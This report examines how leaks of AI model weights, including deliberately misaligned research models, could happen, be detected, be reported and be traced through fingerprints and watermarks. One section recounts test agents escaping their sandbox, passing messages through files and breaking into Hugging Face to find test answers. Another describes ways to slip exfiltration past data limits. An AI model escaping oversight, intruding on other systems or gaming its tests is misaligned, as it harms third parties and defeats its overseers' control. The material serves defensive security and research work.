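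Many deliberately misaligned models can be smaller still, because researchers often save only the changes they made to an existing model. A common technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary training would change every number in a matrix W with d rows and d columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two narrow matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the modified model then uses

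W + BA

in place of W. The original matrix has d² numbers, but the add-on has only 2dr. If d is 4,096 and r is 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%.

The share of the whole model can be even lower, since researchers may modify only some of its matrices. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), add-ons for a model with 9 billion weights contained 4.5 million to 35.8 million numbers, at most 0.39% of the model. At two bytes each, that is 9 to 72 megabytes (MB). *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used the same technique, with r = 32, to make misaligned versions of three public models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each version took 20 to 75 minutes to train on a single chip. These add-ons modified more matrices, so they would be larger, but still no more than a few hundred MB.

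The table shows how long each kind of file would take to copy, first over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and then under RAND's example limit.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 GB a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 130 years |
| Model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 16 months |
| Add-on with 35.8 million numbers | 72 MB | Under 1 second | 2 days |

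The size of the largest models makes them hard to steal, provided that the developer enforces a limit on outgoing data. RAND suggests restricting the number of accounts with a data allowance, for example to 50. Someone who controlled all 50 would still need two and a half years to copy out a file the size of Kimi K3.

Without a limit, size gives much less protection. AI laboratories routinely move large amounts of data (the K2 team's published training data alone comes to 21.6 terabytes), so a transfer of a few hours may not stand out. An intruder can also spread the transfer over a longer period. Copying 1.56 terabytes over 393 days requires only about 4 GB a day, or 0.4 megabits per second, less than a typical video call uses. Or an employee could carry the whole file out on a pocket-sized drive without using the network.

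Thieves can also make the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) lists two versions of a model with 27 billion weights, one almost half the size of the other. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits per weight, which would reduce the 8-billion-weight model from 16 GB to 4 GB. Kimi K3 would shrink much less, since its published file already uses about 4.5 bits per weight. RAND also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It therefore recommends setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller.

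Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. RAND accepts that the limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

Size offers almost no protection for a small add-on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that compact ideas about how to build AI lack a "size defense", and a 72 MB file lacks one too. A thief can download the underlying model and use the add-on with it if the model is public, but has to steal the large file as well if the model is secret, because the add-on is useless without it. File size therefore gives the most protection to misaligned versions of the strongest secret models and the least to small research models built on public ones, whose leaks a developer is least likely to notice.

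### Pathogens and weights compared

Most of the differences between copied weights and escaped pathogens are matters of degree. The Dutch employee who carried poliovirus without symptoms was almost as hard to notice as a secret copy of a model's weights, and a ransom note can reveal a theft within days.

| | Escaped pathogen | Covertly copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-reproduction** | Multiplies in a host and may spread to others | None, unless someone runs a model able to copy itself |
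| **Visible harm** | Often illness, but some infections cause no symptoms | None from copying; victims of misuse may not know which model was involved |
| **Physical loss** | Occasionally a missing vial or a spill, often nothing | Nothing is missing |
| **Lasting evidence** | Antibodies and stored samples can last for years | Logs often expire after 90 days; the copy lasts, but the thief has it |
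| **Holder's motive to hide** | Mixed: laboratories may fear blame, but patients want treatment | Strong for spies and competitors, weak for extortionists |
| **Detection rises mainly with** | Harm | Publicity |

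## How have leaks of AI models come to light, and are they reported?

The best-documented leaks of model weights came to light because somebody posted the files online. Anyone who read the right message board could download the model, so the developers didn't have to detect the leak themselves.

### Leaks that became known because somebody posted the files

In August 2022, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, reportedly obtained the image generator Stable Diffusion several days before its developers officially released the weights as planned. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* mentions the leak only in passing, because its subject is the pornographic deepfakes of celebrities that 4chan users made with the model. Such databases mostly record harms, so a leak that nobody connects with a harm may get no entry.

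NovelAI, a subscription service that writes stories and draws pictures, added its image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a data breach three days later. The model leaked along with source code, but short accounts of the breach often mention only the code, so someone compiling a list of leaked weights from news summaries could easily omit NovelAI. Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, was still trying to get copies removed at the end of November, when the code-sharing site GitHub (2022) published one of its takedown requests. In it, Anlatan complained that one user had distributed "our model and development code" for the second time, and listed 23 other copies of that user's project.

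Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in late February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak, and said that some people had tried to get around the approval process. It sent takedown requests, but people were sharing the files as torrents, which pass directly between users' computers, so no single website could remove them. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

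The last of the four is miqu-1-70b, which a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded to Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The upload page gave the same request format as for models from the French company Mistral. One researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely). Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since, as VentureBeat noted, the company was known for releasing models with little publicity.

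Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a post on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model (reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). Mensch left a comment under the file on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral. He didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file.

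Even though the file was public and many people were examining it, it took three days and a statement from the developer to establish where it came from. People looked so closely partly because miqu performed very well, approaching GPT-4 on one test. A small research model trained to leave out safety warnings would not attract that kind of attention, and strangers might take it for another mediocre model on the site.

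### What would be known if nobody had posted them?

In at least two of the four cases, the weights probably leaked from a computer the developer didn't control. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to a customer. The developers' logs would have shown the authorised downloads but not any later copying on the recipients' machines. If the leakers had kept the files to themselves, Meta and Mistral would probably never have known unless a colleague reported them.

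NovelAI's case is different because an intruder got into the systems of its developer, Anlatan, where a break-in may leave traces. Anlatan might have discovered the theft without learning of it from 4chan.

| Model | How the weights got out | Longest time the leak can have stayed covert | Who might have noticed if nobody had posted the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Not established | Unknown | Perhaps an acquaintance of the person responsible |
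| NovelAI (2022) | Break-in at the developer | Probably days | Perhaps the developer |
| LLaMA (2023) | Someone with approved access, or someone who got around the approval | About a week | Perhaps a colleague at a research institution |
| miqu (2024) | Employee of a customer | About four months | Perhaps a colleague at the customer |

The four months for miqu is an upper limit. According to Mensch's post, Mistral finished the main part of the training in late September 2023, on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, so the employee can't have had the file before then. The true interval may have been a few days.

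If everyone involved had kept quiet, perhaps one of the four leaks would be known today, and possibly none. Four cases are far too few to estimate a percentage, but they show what sort of leak becomes known. As far as anyone can tell, the people who posted these models wanted others to have them. None of the leaks looks like the work of a spy or a competitor.

Spies and competitors are probably interested in weights. Companies that go to great lengths to imitate a rival's model clearly want what it can do. But they may imitate models because they can't steal them, so their efforts are evidence that they have a motive for theft, but not that any theft has succeeded.

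A deliberately misaligned model might be even less likely to come to light this way. The known leaks were discovered because people wanted to share the files, and their interest in doing so will vary a lot from one model to another. Enthusiasts posted LLaMA and miqu because the models were useful, and few people want an assistant that hides dangers from them. Someone might still post such a model as a curiosity, or to embarrass the laboratory that made it.

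Several of the most widely reported leaks of 2025 and 2026 involved source code or access to a model, not model weights, but they still show how developers find out about other kinds of intrusion.

### Misuse that providers can look up in their records

Journalists revealed that a group of users had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. The users still had access when Bloomberg reported on them later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned about the group from the press.

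The group's success shows that access was easier than Anthropic intended, which makes other intrusions more likely but doesn't show that any took place. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, went further, telling Fortune that if a random online forum could get access, China must already have it. He also pointed out that about 40 companies had received access, so thousands of people could probably use the model.

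A provider in this position can search its own or its partners' records for other suspicious users, if those records still exist, but no comparable search is possible for copied weights.

Imitation leaves even more records, because distillation takes a large number of carefully constructed questions, as Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains. Providers limit what one customer can do, so imitators may need many accounts. Suppose that they use 5,000 accounts and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attracting the provider's attention. If those chances are independent, the chance that the provider notices at least one account is

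1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.99

or 99%. In practice one good disguise may protect every account, because the same people run them all. But once the provider has identified one account, it can search for others that ask similar questions or share payment details. A developer that discovers one stolen copy of its weights has no such way of finding the rest.

Lists of incidents don't always distinguish imitation from theft. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, uses "theft" for Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms extracted its model's abilities through networks of accounts. The same entry covers a packaging error that led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, but neither event involved copied weights.

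### An attack that the victim noticed first

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published detailed timelines, which show how hard it can be to trace an attack to the model behind it. The incident was not a weight leak, and neither account mentions copied weights.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. They had no direct internet access and were supposed to fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory. They found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

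Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of security signals flagged by its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort through them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Its staff had reconstructed the sequence of the attack by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, but they still didn't know which model was responsible, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or one that the attacker had downloaded.

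OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents misbehaving inside the company's own network, and at first nothing connected this with the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

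OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had caused the incident, and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned other activity by the agents. By then, Hugging Face had detected, stopped and publicised the break-in.

The two companies identified the model behind the attack because each had half of the evidence. If a thief had instead copied the same model and run it on private hardware, Hugging Face would still have had the 17,000 events, but OpenAI would have had no alert, stored passwords or server name to compare with them. The attack would have been recorded as a cyberattack by an unknown model, with no record anywhere of the leak that made it possible.

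### What later searches found

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions when the company saw signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents through files on Artifactory. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced this to the security test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory had broken down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had found another way out.

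The managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the agents' message board at the time, or didn't understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. An alert therefore counts as detection only when someone recognises what it means. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the day OpenAI understood that its models had attacked another company.

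By 28 July, a closer review by OpenAI had found that the agents also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. According to the technical report, agents had also used six exposed passwords on 26 May to create a project on Hugging Face and set up a small relay there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

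OpenAI's search for its own copies of the model is the part most relevant to weight leaks. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It had overlooked one of its own authorised copies for six days while urgently searching for them, and a copy hidden by someone else would be much harder to find.

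Incidents at other developers soon came to light. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted some of these disclosures, either because companies searched their old test records or because they became more willing to publish what they already knew. Models were also getting better at breaking into computers, so some of the increase in reports may reflect an increase in incidents.

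California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleges more than 80 escapes. The alleged count is not directly comparable with the handful of incidents that companies have described, because a higher count can come from a more thorough search or a broader definition. Under a broad definition, an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that takes over another company's servers could both count as escapes.

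Theft by an employee can also go unnoticed until something prompts a search. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced charges against a Google engineer for stealing trade secrets about AI while secretly working for two Chinese companies. It did not describe the material as model weights. According to the indictment, he uploaded files from May 2022 to May 2023. Google found the uploads when it searched his network history, after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in China as the head of his own company.

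In a more recent case, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026, about two days after someone had put it there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations. Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI said no weights, source code or customer data were taken, so by the company's account this was not a weight leak.

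By late November, prosecutors were also alleging that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). If the allegations are true, the recorder was the easiest part to notice because it was a device in a room that people used, while uploading a file leaves nothing for a colleague to find.

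### Incidents that companies kept quiet

A company that notices an intrusion may decide not to tell the public. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board that April, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The executives had kept it private because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. They didn't inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, so this was not a weight leak. But a list of breaches based on public reports would have omitted this one for more than a year.

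The AI music company Suno determined in November 2025 that it had suffered a security incident, and later confirmed the hack to the news site 404 Media. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* quotes Suno as saying that the incident mainly involved outdated source code and that no sensitive personal information was compromised. But the stolen material reportedly includes email addresses and phone numbers of hundreds of thousands of customers. Companies judge for themselves how serious an incident is, and they have an interest in judging it minor.

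A developer whose model weights were stolen might or might not disclose the theft. The theft would embarrass the developer and might worry investors and governments. It would also be easy to keep quiet if the thief wanted secrecy too. Meta and Mistral could not keep their leaks secret, because the files were already online when journalists and users asked about them.

### Which thefts of weights must developers report?

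Governments have begun to require reports, but the rules differ in whether a theft counts before anyone has been hurt.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include someone accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation or copying them out of the developer's systems, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a spy has copied its model therefore does not have to report the theft under this provision if nobody has been injured.

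The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to report any theft of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Later amendments replaced most of the text with California's, including its definition of an incident. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days.

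The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the strictest of the three on this point. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right. Companies that have signed the code must send a first report to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, within five days of learning of a breach or reasonably suspecting one. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign. The EU's AI Act binds developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign, but it defines a serious incident by its harmful consequences, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

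| Rules | Does a silent theft of weights count? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, only if it results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No, same condition as in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that have signed | 5 days |

None of the three requires the developer to tell the public about a theft. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though the state is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Researchers counting leaks may therefore get totals, but not the details needed to check whether two reports describe the same event.

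US securities rules require companies listed on US stock exchanges to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, although the government can delay disclosure for national security reasons. The theft of a flagship model might well be material to its developer, but the theft of a small research model almost certainly would not be.

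Small models are mostly outside the AI laws as well. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model belongs in its most capable class above 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. Qwen3-8B, the model that Kane and colleagues modified, has about 8 billion weights, and its developer reports 36 trillion tokens of training text. That gives

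6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

operations, about a sixth of the European threshold and less than a fiftieth of the Californian one. A misaligned version of a frontier model would be covered in California, because the law counts the computing used to train the original model along with any later changes.

California's injury condition is hard to meet because someone has to be hurt and investigators then have to connect the injury with the stolen model. If one in ten thefts that developers notice eventually contributed to an injury, and investigators made the connection in one in five of those cases, the duty to report would apply to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the thefts that developers notice. These numbers are invented, but the Hugging Face case suggests that making the connection would be difficult. Investigators there needed records from the model's developer, and a thief would have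 no reason to provide any.

Canada's rules for pathogens, by contrast, count an accident even if it infected nobody. Under a condition like California's, at most three of the 71 incidents that Canadian laboratories reported in 2024 would have been reportable. Because of this difference in rules, the reported accident rate for Canadian laboratories and the reported theft rate for Californian AI companies would differ greatly even if both groups noticed every loss and obeyed the law.

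## Can fingerprints and watermarks show that a model is a copy?

Establishing where the miqu file had come from took a statement from Mistral. An investigator who has a suspect model can also look for evidence in the model itself, much as scientists compare an escaped microbe's genome with stored strains. This evidence is called a fingerprint, a feature of the weights or behaviour that copies and descendants tend to keep. Some fingerprints arise naturally during training, and those the developer plants on purpose are called watermarks.

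A fingerprint test can miss a real copy or mistake an unrelated model for one. The detection rate is the share of real copies that the test recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that it identifies as copies.

### Matching the file

The simplest test compares hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The developer stores the hash of each checkpoint, and the investigator checks whether the suspect file's hash matches one of them. Different files practically never have the same hash, so false positives aren't a concern. The investigator needs the file but doesn't have to run the model.

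A hash can identify an exact copy of a model file, but changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. People often change model files for innocent reasons, such as saving them in another format or storing the weights less precisely (quantising them). A mismatch is therefore almost no evidence about where a model came from. The miqu file was quantised, so its hash would not have matched that of Mistral's original weights.

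### Comparing weights and internal activity

An investigator who has the file can use a more forgiving test and compare the weights directly. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried several such tests on 56 public models from seven families. Each family contained an original and versions that other people had fine-tuned (trained further), compressed or merged with other models. A pair counted as a match if its similarity was at least 0.5. Comparing the weights directly recognised 91.7% of the related pairs with no false matches, but it couldn't handle one type of quantised model at all.

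Other tests run both models on the same texts and compare the long lists of numbers that each layer produces. One such method, REEF, recognised every related pair, but it also classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Tang and colleagues found that its similarity measure is biased when there are few texts and the lists are long, so even two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. After they corrected the bias, unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

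Their own method measures how the lists change from layer to layer. For each of 200 texts, it records how much each layer changes the list, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the list has moved from its starting point. With the same threshold of 0.5, it matched all 98 related pairs and none of the 672 unrelated ones.

The false-positive rate could be above zero even with no errors in 672 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a true rate of 3/672, or about 0.45%, would still produce no errors one time in twenty. They aren't fully independent, because the same 56 models appear repeatedly.

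*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces each model to eight numbers calculated from its weights, without running the model. The method separated related from unrelated models perfectly in a set of 29 pairs. It was less accurate in a larger set of 120 pairs, where it recognised 90% of the related pairs but also matched 4.4% of the unrelated ones.

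### Comparing answers to chosen questions

Often the investigator can only send the suspect model questions and read its answers. Scholars of old manuscripts face a similar problem, and work out which text was copied from which by looking for shared mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

The researchers first ask the original model 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, with the four options in different orders. They keep questions to which the model consistently and confidently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The investigator asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's wrong answer. Choosing the questions requires access to the original's internal scores,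 but testing the suspect requires only its written answers.

In one example, a descendant of the original model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 selected questions. An unrelated model from the same developer matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, setting the threshold so that about 1% of unrelated pairs would count as matches. The test identified 86 of the 98 related pairs. They warn against using a match as the only basis for an accusation.

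Models can also behave alike without one being a copy of the other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 models were most likely to produce after each of 250 prompts. These words overlapped slightly more between models trained separately on identical data, with no shared weights, than between fine-tuned models and the models they came from (0.48 against 0.39, where 1 is complete overlap). Two laboratories that train on the same public text could therefore produce models that look related.

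### Testing for a planted response

A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by teaching the model responses that no other model would have a reason to give. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), Russinovich, Cai and Salem describe one such test. (They call the planted responses fingerprints and reserve "watermark" for marks in generated text.)

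The developer writes ten unusual questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". A hash function, applied to each question together with both full lists, assigns one of the answers to that question. Because the developer can't choose the pairs freely, it is very hard to invent a set afterwards that fits somebody else's model. The developer then trains the model until it reliably gives the assigned answers. To test a suspect model, an investigator asks it the ten questions and declares a match if at least two of the responses begin with the assigned answer.

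Let q be the chance that an unrelated model gives the assigned answer to one question. Russinovich and colleagues measured this on models without the mark, found that it was below 1 in 1,000, and used 0.001 for the calculation. If the ten questions are independent, the chance of two or more accidental matches is one minus the chances of no match and of exactly one:

1 − (1 − q)^10 − 10q(1 − q)^9 ≈ 0.000045

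or about 1 in 22,000. A real copy that gives each assigned answer with 90% probability would fail the test about once in 100 million attempts.

The result depends heavily on q. If an unrelated model picked at random from the list of 256 answers, q would be 1/256 and the false-positive rate would rise to about 1 in 1,500. The calculation also assumes that the ten replies are independent, which is false for a model that begins every reply with "Sure".

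Requiring three matches instead of two would reduce the false-positive rate to about 1 in 8 million, and the test would still recognise almost all copies with an intact mark. But if later changes to the model had weakened the mark so that each question succeeded only 20% of the time, requiring three matches would reduce the share of copies recognised from 62% to 32%.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the mark more durable by spreading it over 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each. The answers spell out an eight-character name in an error-correcting code, so the test can recover the name even if many answers have changed. If unrelated models answered at random, the chance of an accidental match would be about 2 in 10³³. Real models don't answer at random, so the true rate is probably higher, though nobody could measure a rate anywhere near that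 small.

That calculation also requires the developer to fix the questions and the code in advance. Someone who first collected a model's answers could choose a code that turned them into any name, then claim the model. Hong and colleagues therefore have the developer deposit a hash of the secret details with a timestamping service before releasing the model.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, plant a habit instead of fixed answers. Their models learn to build the conclusions of their maths answers according to a few secret patterns. Some conclusions fit a pattern by chance, and tests on unmarked models suggested that this happens in at most 2.95% of answers. For 100 questions and a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000, a standard statistical bound gives a threshold of

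100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

which they round up to 22. In the default setting, the marked models showed the patterns in 96 to 100 of 100 answers.

| Study | What it compares | Models and changes | Copies recognised | False positives |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tang and colleagues | Activity inside the model | 56 models; fine-tuning, merging, compression | 98 of 98 pairs | 0 of 672 pairs |
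| Zhang and colleagues | Shared wrong answers | 56 models; fine-tuning, merging, compression | 86 of 98 pairs | About 1%, set in advance |
| Hong and colleagues | 192 planted answers | 3 marked models; fine-tuning, merging, compression | 39 of 39 tests | 0 of 3 unmarked models |
| Sun and colleagues | Planted patterns in maths answers | 3 marked models; compression, altered instructions and text | 57 of 57 tests | 0 of 3 unmarked models |

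The perfect scores for planted marks come from only three marked models in each study, which the researchers tested repeatedly under different conditions. Three unmarked models are too few to estimate the false positive rate well. A test that wrongly matched half of all unrelated models would still correctly reject all three one time in eight.

Results can also look worse when another team runs the test. Russinovich and colleagues report that their marks survived further training in most cases. Sun and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, tested the same technique on a different model, and the mark survived two of four rounds of fine-tuning. A determined holder or several recipients working together can also weaken some marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) found this for simple marks that differ from copy to copy.

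A mark is also less useful for counting leaks if it passes to models that imitate the marked one. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 examples, only 5% of which were the marked model's answers to maths questions. The new model showed the secret patterns in 57 of 100 answers, well above the threshold, although it had learned them from the marked model's text. Such a mark can help a company detect distillation, but a match doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights. The ten-question marks did not pass to the new model in the same experiment, so a match on those is better evidence of a leak.

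### Recognising the dangerous version

Many deliberately misaligned models are small modifications of a public model, which makes their leaks hard to detect with natural fingerprints. Suppose one of the models that Kane and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B turned up on a hosting site. A natural fingerprint would probably show that it descends from Qwen3-8B, but the same is true of every harmless model that hobbyists and companies have built from it, so the match would give nobody a reason to suspect a leak.

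Most fingerprinting methods are designed to recognise a model however much a thief has altered it, because companies want to protect their property. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 modified models to the correct base family out of six. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) show the drawback. They tested an existing fingerprinting method on versions of public models with the safety behaviour removed, and it generally identified them as the safe originals.

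Closely related models are harder to tell apart than unrelated ones. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) measured how small changes to a question shift a model's preferences among four answers. Its method found the documented parent in all 22 cases, but the scores separated the parent less clearly from other models in the same family than from unrelated models. In Wu and colleagues' study, the true parent ranked first in one of five cases and second in the other four. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that some closely related models are easy to tell apart, but its tests did only slightly better than chance on others.

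Richardeau and colleagues designed a test to be sensitive to small differences between models. They ask a model to produce a random sequence using two words and look for regularities, since models are bad at producing random sequences and each version deviates from randomness in its own way. With 32 requests, the test identified the right version out of 237 in 77% of cases. It was much less reliable when the model might not be on the list at all. When 10% of versions were not on the list, the test flagged only 41% of those as new, and only 23% of the versions it flagged were actually new. An investigator looking for a leak usually faces this harder case, because the laboratory will never have seen almost any of the models on a hosting site.

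If the suspect is a public model W with an add-on BA, an investigator who has the file can subtract W to get BA, which the laboratory can compare with its own add-on. In principle this identifies the exact version, although rounding or further training could blur such a small difference.

The other option is to test for the dangerous behaviour itself. Kane and colleagues briefly train a suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. Models that already had the behaviour hidden in them learned it faster than otherwise similar models that didn't. This separated all five of their misaligned models from the controls, which ordinary questioning had failed to do. But the investigator has to guess which behaviour to look for, and a positive result wouldn't show whose model it was, because two laboratories can train models to misbehave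 in the same way.

### Marks unique to each copy

A planted mark can identify the dangerous version directly, because the laboratory adds it to that version and not to the public base model. Russinovich and colleagues also planted their ten questions in small LoRA add-ons and verified these marks in at most two attempts.

The laboratory can also give each recipient a copy with a different mark. If a copy turns up in public, the mark shows which recipient's copy it was. *EmbTracker* (2026), which deals with models that several organisations train together, defines tracing as a test that either identifies one recipient or reports that the model came from none of them. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes proving who owns a model from identifying who received it. A mark shared by every copy can establish ownership but can't narrow down the source of a leak.

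The eight-character name in Hong and colleagues' method can identify far more recipients than any laboratory has. Russinovich and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme in which every pair of copies shares at least two planted questions, so the mark remains useful even if recipients work together. This takes at least N(N − 1) questions for N copies. Ten copies would need at least 90, and the roughly 40 companies that had access to Claude Mythos Preview would have needed at least 1,560 if each had received a copy of its weights.

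A match with a recipient's mark doesn't prove that the recipient leaked the model, because a hacker may have stolen it from the recipient's computers. This could have happened to any of the research groups that received LLaMA. Investigators can use the mark to decide whose logs to examine first.

Marks also protect only the files that contain them. If a laboratory adds the mark at the end of training, earlier checkpoints and any copies researchers had already made remain unmarked. To cover every file, the laboratory would have to mark each checkpoint when saving it and keep a record of every copy.

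### Could a mark disturb the experiment?

Researchers who study misaligned models have reason to hesitate before planting a watermark in them, because a planted response is itself a hidden behaviour that appears only under special conditions, much like the ones in Kane and colleagues' models. Russinovich and colleagues describe their mark as a benign backdoor. A team testing whether an auditing method can find hidden behaviour might find the watermark instead, or might train a model to hide one thing and accidentally make it better at hiding another.

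The available measurements suggest that marking a model does little harm to its general ability. Russinovich and colleagues found that scores on six standard tests changed by about 1% or less for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores for other models changed more. One kind of mark raised the instruction-following score by 47% in the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training, probably because the extra training included many varied instructions. The average scores of Hong and colleagues' three models fell by at most two percentage points.

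But these experiments don't measure general ability. Hong and colleagues' method teaches a model to reverse its answers to about 96 factual questions, and many of the new answers are false. That may not matter to a company selling a chatbot, but it could matter in a study of when models lie. Sun and colleagues' method changes how a model phrases its conclusions across a whole subject, which would be awkward in a study of how models present their reasoning. None of these studies tested whether a mark affects deception, sycophancy or resistance to shutdown.

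Laboratories can reduce the problem by planting the same kind of mark in the misaligned model and the control, so that any side effect appears in both. They can also run part of the experiment on an unmarked pair and check that the results agree, or choose a mark unrelated to the subject of the study. In an experiment about medical advice, for example, the questions used to check for the mark could be meaningless strings of text. This adds work, but for a small add-on it may take only a few hours of computing. Russinovich and colleagues needed between about one and ten hours to mark Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

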